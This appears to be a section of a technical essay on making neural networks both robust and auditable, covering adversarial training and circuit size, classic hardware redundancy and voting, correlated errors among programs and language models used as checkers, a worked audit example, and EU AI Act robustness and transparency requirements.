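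Bereska and colleagues infer that a network with spare capacity adds features for defence, while one without spare capacity loses some. This could explain why Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in ResNet18, since their versions had to distinguish 1,000 classes. But the measure depends on how well the autoencoder works, and some networks didn't fit the pattern. Mild adversarial training increased the number of features in these networks, and stronger training reduced it.

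These results show that robust networks don't always have less superposition, so this can't be a general explanation for why they might be clearer. But extra features don't necessarily make a network harder to read. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a robust network may replace meaningless shortcuts with a larger number of recognisable features, but they didn't test whether people could interpret them.

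### Comparing the circuits of robust and ordinary models

Clear gradients and recognisable features don't guarantee a simple circuit. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, directly compared circuits in two versions of GPT-2 Small, both trained further on the same billion tokens of text. For one version, half of the training objective came from adversarial inputs, made by altering the lists of numbers that represent the tokens rather than the words themselves.

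The robust version resisted these attacks much better. An attack raised its loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the ordinary version. Both still completed sentences with the right indirect object more than 99% of the time. On these sentences, the robust version used 26% fewer of its autoencoder's features at the most relevant words (1,196 against 1,612).

Elimadi then ranked the model's 32,491 connections by their estimated importance to the task and kept only the highest-ranked ones. Elimadi replaced the signals in the other connections with those the model produces when the two names in the sentence are swapped. The table gives the smallest circuit tested that recovered each share of the model's preference for the right name.

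| Share recovered | Connections, ordinary version | Connections, robust version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

A rough account of the ordinary version would be at least as easy to produce as one of the robust version. At 95%, however, the ordinary version needed about half of all its connections, while the robust one needed only about 6%. Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the result held up in other models. Five more versions with weaker adversarial training also needed 2,000 connections at 95%. With a different training text, the ordinary version needed 8,000 and the robust one 2,000.

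This is good evidence for the clarity view, because the two versions were the same size and almost equally accurate on the task. But on another task, completing a range of years with a later year, the robust version's score fell from 0.67 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no useful preference. The gain in legibility may therefore have reduced other abilities, as the budget view would predict.

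The method used to rank connections could also have favoured the robust version. It estimates importance from gradients, which are more reliable in a smoother model, so some of the ordinary version's extra connections may reflect a poor ranking. Poor ranking can't be the whole explanation, since the ordinary version had the smaller circuit at 70%.

Even the robust circuit is far too large for a person to follow connection by connection. The weight-sparse model's circuit for quotation marks had only 9 connections, although weight-sparse models are much less capable and their circuits use smaller parts. Elimadi did not try to explain what the 2,000 connections do, and did not test whether the large circuits included every backup. A search for backups covered only circuits of 10 to 14 components, which reproduced the behaviour poorly.

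Backups matter because a model that resists adversarial inputs may still be easy to damage. In Dangarikar and Merkel's experiment, adversarial training made a small network less tolerant of lost weights. Ablating random connections in both versions of GPT-2 would show whether the version with the smaller circuit is also easier to damage.

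## How to build systems that are both robust and auditable

The backups in GPT-2 Small were hard to find because training had produced them and left no record of where they were. Engineers have deliberately added backups to computers since the 1950s, and those are easy to find because they appear on the wiring diagram. The same approach could work for learned systems, but it adds parts, reduces performance or lengthens testing, and it helps much less when the backups tend to fail together.

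### Three copies and a vote

In triple modular redundancy, three identical modules do the same job on the same input, and a voting circuit passes on whatever at least two of them output. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, credit the mathematician John von Neumann with the idea and work out what it achieves. Let r be the chance that one module keeps working for the required time. If the modules fail independently and the voter is perfect, the system works when all three modules work or when exactly two do:

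R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³

If each module works with probability r = 0.9, the voting system works with probability R = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972. The chance of failure falls from 10% to 2.8%, but the system needs three times the parts plus the voter. With r = 0.99, the chance of failure falls from 1% to 0.03%, so voting reduces failures by a larger factor when the modules are already good. If r is below 0.5, voting makes failure more likely because broken modules usually outvote working ones.

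How finely the designer divides the machine also matters. Lyons and Vanderkulk consider a computer that must run for as long as its average time to failure, which it has a 37% chance of doing. By their formula, three whole computers and a perfect voter would have only a 31% chance. Dividing the computer into 67 modules and tripling each raises the chance to 95%, with voters that are 99.9% reliable, and makes the machine 3.2 times its original size. The best result is 98.8%, with about 1,000 modules, but the voters then take up as much equipment as the modules and the machine is six times the original size.

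This kind of redundancy adds very little for a person to learn, because someone who understands one module needs to know only that there are three of them and a vote. Ablating a single module still has no visible effect, but the diagram shows which joint ablations to try. In a system with 67 groups of three modules, it reduces the number of pairs to test from 20,100 to 201.

However, voting hides dead modules. A group that has lost one module still gives correct outputs, but it now needs both of the others, so its reliability is 0.9² = 0.81, below a single module's 0.9. The voter should therefore report every disagreement. Bagchi's *Reliable Hardware Design* contrasts this masking of errors with designs that keep a spare on standby, and NASA describes spacecraft computers that leave their spares unpowered until they detect a permanent fault. Standby spares save power, but they help only if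 something detects the fault.

### Multiplexing and error-correcting codes

Von Neumann also proposed multiplexing, for machines in which every component, including the voters, makes occasional errors. It replaces each wire with a bundle of wires and each gate with many gates. A bundle counts as 1 if nearly all its wires carry a 1, and as 0 if hardly any do. After each step of the computation, the machine shuffles the wires and takes majority votes among random groups of three. If a share p of the wires is wrong, the share after voting is about 3p² − 2p³, so 10% falls to 2.8% after one round and 0.23% after two. If each vote goes wrong 0.5% of the time, the share settles just above 0.5%, and the bundle stays readable.

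A person can follow such a machine by tracking its bundles, without knowing what each wire does. But a bundle may need thousands of wires, so multiplexing needs far more hardware than tripling.

Error-correcting codes can protect stored data with far fewer extra bits than tripling every bit. Richard Hamming's 1950 code adds three check bits to every four data bits. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in a particular group of bits even. If one bit flips, the groups with odd counts show which bit it was, so the system can both correct the fault and report its location. If each bit has a 0.99 probability of staying correct, all four data bits survive 96.1% of the time without protection, 99.8% with the code, and 99.9% with tripling. The code needs 1.75 times as many bits as the unprotected data, while tripling needs three times as many.

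Most computations on coded data give results that no longer follow the code's rules. Combining two coded words with AND, for example, usually gives an invalid word. An engineer can therefore protect a neural network's stored weights with little overhead, but protecting the calculations that use them is harder.

### Copies that fail together

The figures above assume that failures are independent. Suppose instead that each module still fails 10% of the time, but that 3 of those 10 percentage points come from a shared cause that disables all three modules. The trio's reliability falls from 0.972 to 0.956, and adding more copies cannot raise it above 0.97. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

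Identical copies of a program share every mistake, so some engineers proposed having separate teams write different versions and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to determine whether radar signals justified launching an interceptor missile, all from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with a trusted program's.

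Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same mistakes in geometry; for instance, more than one overlooked a way that three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting among versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

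In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They got 48 acceptable programs from different combinations of agent, model and programming language. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same error about the smallest circle that encloses three points, and changing the language or the agent did not prevent it. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that accounted for over half of all the failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173.

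Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

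Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their average correlation was 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but we would expect fewer than one such item if the models erred independently.

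A vote also can't produce an answer that none of the voters gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could have been right more than 94.8% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Part of that shortfall may come from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones, but models that were wrong also chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

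This matters for auditing as well, because developers increasingly use one model to check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 10%, the chance is 1% with independent errors and 4.2% with ρ = 0.36. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers it to 3.3%, whereas keeping ρ at 0.36 and halving both error rates lowers it to 2.0%.

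Gorbett and colleagues measured those two values of ρ as averages for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Choosing different families barely changed how often both accepted a false claim. The rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Reading internal activity instead of written answers reduced shared errors, but only because it was more accurate, as the errors were just as correlated.

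An auditor can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is below 72 and also that it is above 72, they must share at least one error. The check misses any case in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

### Design choices for learned systems, and what they cost

A developer can explicitly build backups into a learned system. The simplest way is to run three copies of a trained network and compare their outputs. This protects against a hardware fault in one copy but not against a misleading input, which causes the same error in all three. Separately trained networks will differ more, though the evidence on correlated errors suggests they differ less than one might hope.

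Alternatively, the developer can triple particular modules inside a network and make them communicate only through fixed interfaces. A module's copies can then affect the rest of the network only through the voter, so an auditor knows where to look. This triples the computation those modules need and may reduce accuracy, because ordinary training produces groups of neurons whose connections mostly lead outside the group. Training can also create backups inside each module that the developer didn't design. Schiffman's small arithmetic models stayed compact when weight decay stopped after they had learned the task, so stopping it at that point might discourage such backups, but nobody knows whether this works in large models.

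Weight-sparse training makes circuits small enough to copy without adding many nodes. The copies would use some of the spare capacity of a wider network. If 1% of nodes fail at random, tripling the 12-node circuit for quotation marks, with a perfect voter, would raise its chance of surviving from 89% to 96%. If 10% fail, tripling the whole circuit would lower the chance from 28% to 19%, so the developer would have to triple smaller pieces, as Lyons and Vanderkulk did, and use more voters. The copies and voters would add to the already large amount of computation that sparse models need.

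Varying the training conditions is another way to make a system robust, and it needs no explicit spares. Thompson proposed evolving systems in an "environment of faults", where each candidate must work while parts of it are broken. This can require a lot of testing. With 50 candidates and 1,000 possible faults, testing every combination takes 50,000 trials per generation instead of 50. Testing only a few random faults takes fewer trials, but it favors candidates that happen to avoid the faults that would have hurt them. Thompson suggested evolving the faults too, so that they concentrate on current weak points. The computer scientist Daniel Hillis had already done this with test cases for sorting networks, and it worked better than just varying the cases. However, the two evolving populations may cycle without improving.

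The effect of varied training conditions on legibility depends on what varies. A tone circuit that had to work on several chips could also be simulated in standard software. But when Milano and Nolfi trained circuits with random gate faults, the circuits had more working parts. A developer who trains with faults should therefore expect undocumented backups and look for them afterwards.

The remaining option is to leave a component partly unexplained and add a simple safeguard around it. For circuits like the tone discriminator, Thompson and Layzell proposed a mechanism that detects a failure and resets the circuit to a safe state, and that is simple enough for engineers to verify. Knight and Leveson describe two similar systems. On the Airbus A310, two different programs control the flaps and slats on the wings. If their outputs stay too far apart, the system disconnects, and the crew can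 land safely without it. On some Swedish railways, signals turn red if two programs disagree.

This approach requires a safe state, which a train has and an aircraft's main flight controls may not. It also causes unnecessary stops. If two programs each fail on 1% of inputs and the failures are independent, the system stops on about 2% of inputs and misses a joint failure on 0.01%. With a correlation of 0.25, joint failures rise to about 0.26%, and the comparison misses every one in which both programs give the same wrong output. The mechanism can catch only the failures on its list, so it still requires some understanding of the inner part.

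### An audit from start to finish

Auditors should begin by specifying a disturbance and a claim that tests could refute. For example, suppose a network of 20 modules reads postcodes from envelopes with 95% accuracy. The disturbance is the complete loss of one or two modules, and the developer claims that losing any one lowers accuracy by at most 5 percentage points and losing any two lowers it by at most 10. This claim is specific enough to check, unlike "the network is robust". Claiming that the network has no hidden backups would be too broad, because no current method can guarantee finding them all.

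The auditor should next ablate each module on its own, using enough test images to detect small effects. With 1,000 images in each condition, the standard error of a difference in accuracy is about 1 point, so a 2-point loss would barely be detectable. With 10,000 images, the standard error is about a third of a point. The auditor should also replace a module's output with realistic values instead of zero. Suppose ablating either module A or module B alone lowers accuracy by 2 points, and ablating any other single module lowers it by no more than 5. Then the first half of the claim holds.

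There are only 190 pairs of modules, so the auditor can test them all. Removing A and B together costs 40 points:

interaction = 40 − 2 − 2 = 36 points

This one result refutes the second half of the claim. Confirming that half would have required testing all 190 pairs, and a similar claim about three modules would require 1,140 more tests. The Shapley value of each module is (2 + 38)/2 = 20 points, ten times the 2 points measured by ablating it alone.

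The auditor now has to explain the interaction and test the explanation on new kinds of damage. Suppose A and B each send a signal of strength 1 to a later module, which works well if it receives at least 0.8. The later module might use whichever signal is stronger, so that A and B back each other up, or it might add the two signals. Both explanations fit the results so far, but they imply different results under partial damage, so the auditor weakens A and B in steps, much as Ahmad and colleagues did with their doses. The auditor should write down the predictions before running the tests. All the numbers in the table are invented.

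| Strength of A and B | Predicted loss if the later module uses the stronger signal | Predicted loss if it adds them | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | About 40 points | About 2 points | 3 points |
| 0.3 and 0.6 | About 40 points | About 2 points | 12 points |

The first test strongly supports addition. The second result is closer to the prediction from addition but doesn't match it. The later module may give A more weight than B, or the loss may begin gradually before the total falls to 0.8. The auditor could test both explanations by swapping the strengths and trying smaller steps.

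The final report should include whatever the auditor can't resolve and the tests that nobody ran. Here, it should state that the claim about two modules is false, that A and B probably add their signals, that unequal damage does more harm than simple addition would predict, and that nobody tested three modules at once or damage inside a module. It should also identify the exact version of the network, since further training could change any of these results.

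The auditor can check the method by asking the developer to hide a known pair of backups in a copy of the network. If the audit misses them, finding no others is only weak evidence that none exist.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires "high-risk" systems to be both robust and transparent. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assists in surgery. It also says that people often can't find out why an AI system made a particular decision.

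Article 15 of the Act, as published in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The article also requires protection against adversarial inputs where appropriate. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. A system's instructions must also state its tested level of robustness and any known circumstances that could affect that level.

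These requirements are compatible, but a system can meet both without being auditable in the sense used here. A provider could add a backup, report the test results and explain how to interpret the outputs without giving an outsider any way to check for hidden backups inside the network. Article 13 mainly concerns whether users can understand the outputs, rather than what each internal part does.

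Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, signed on 8 July 2026, amended the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

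One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A system that meets the official European standards counts as complying with the matching legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. The Commission requested these standards in 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one, on how providers manage quality. Providers still have no official European standard for how much redundancy is enough, or for how to test whether backups fail together.
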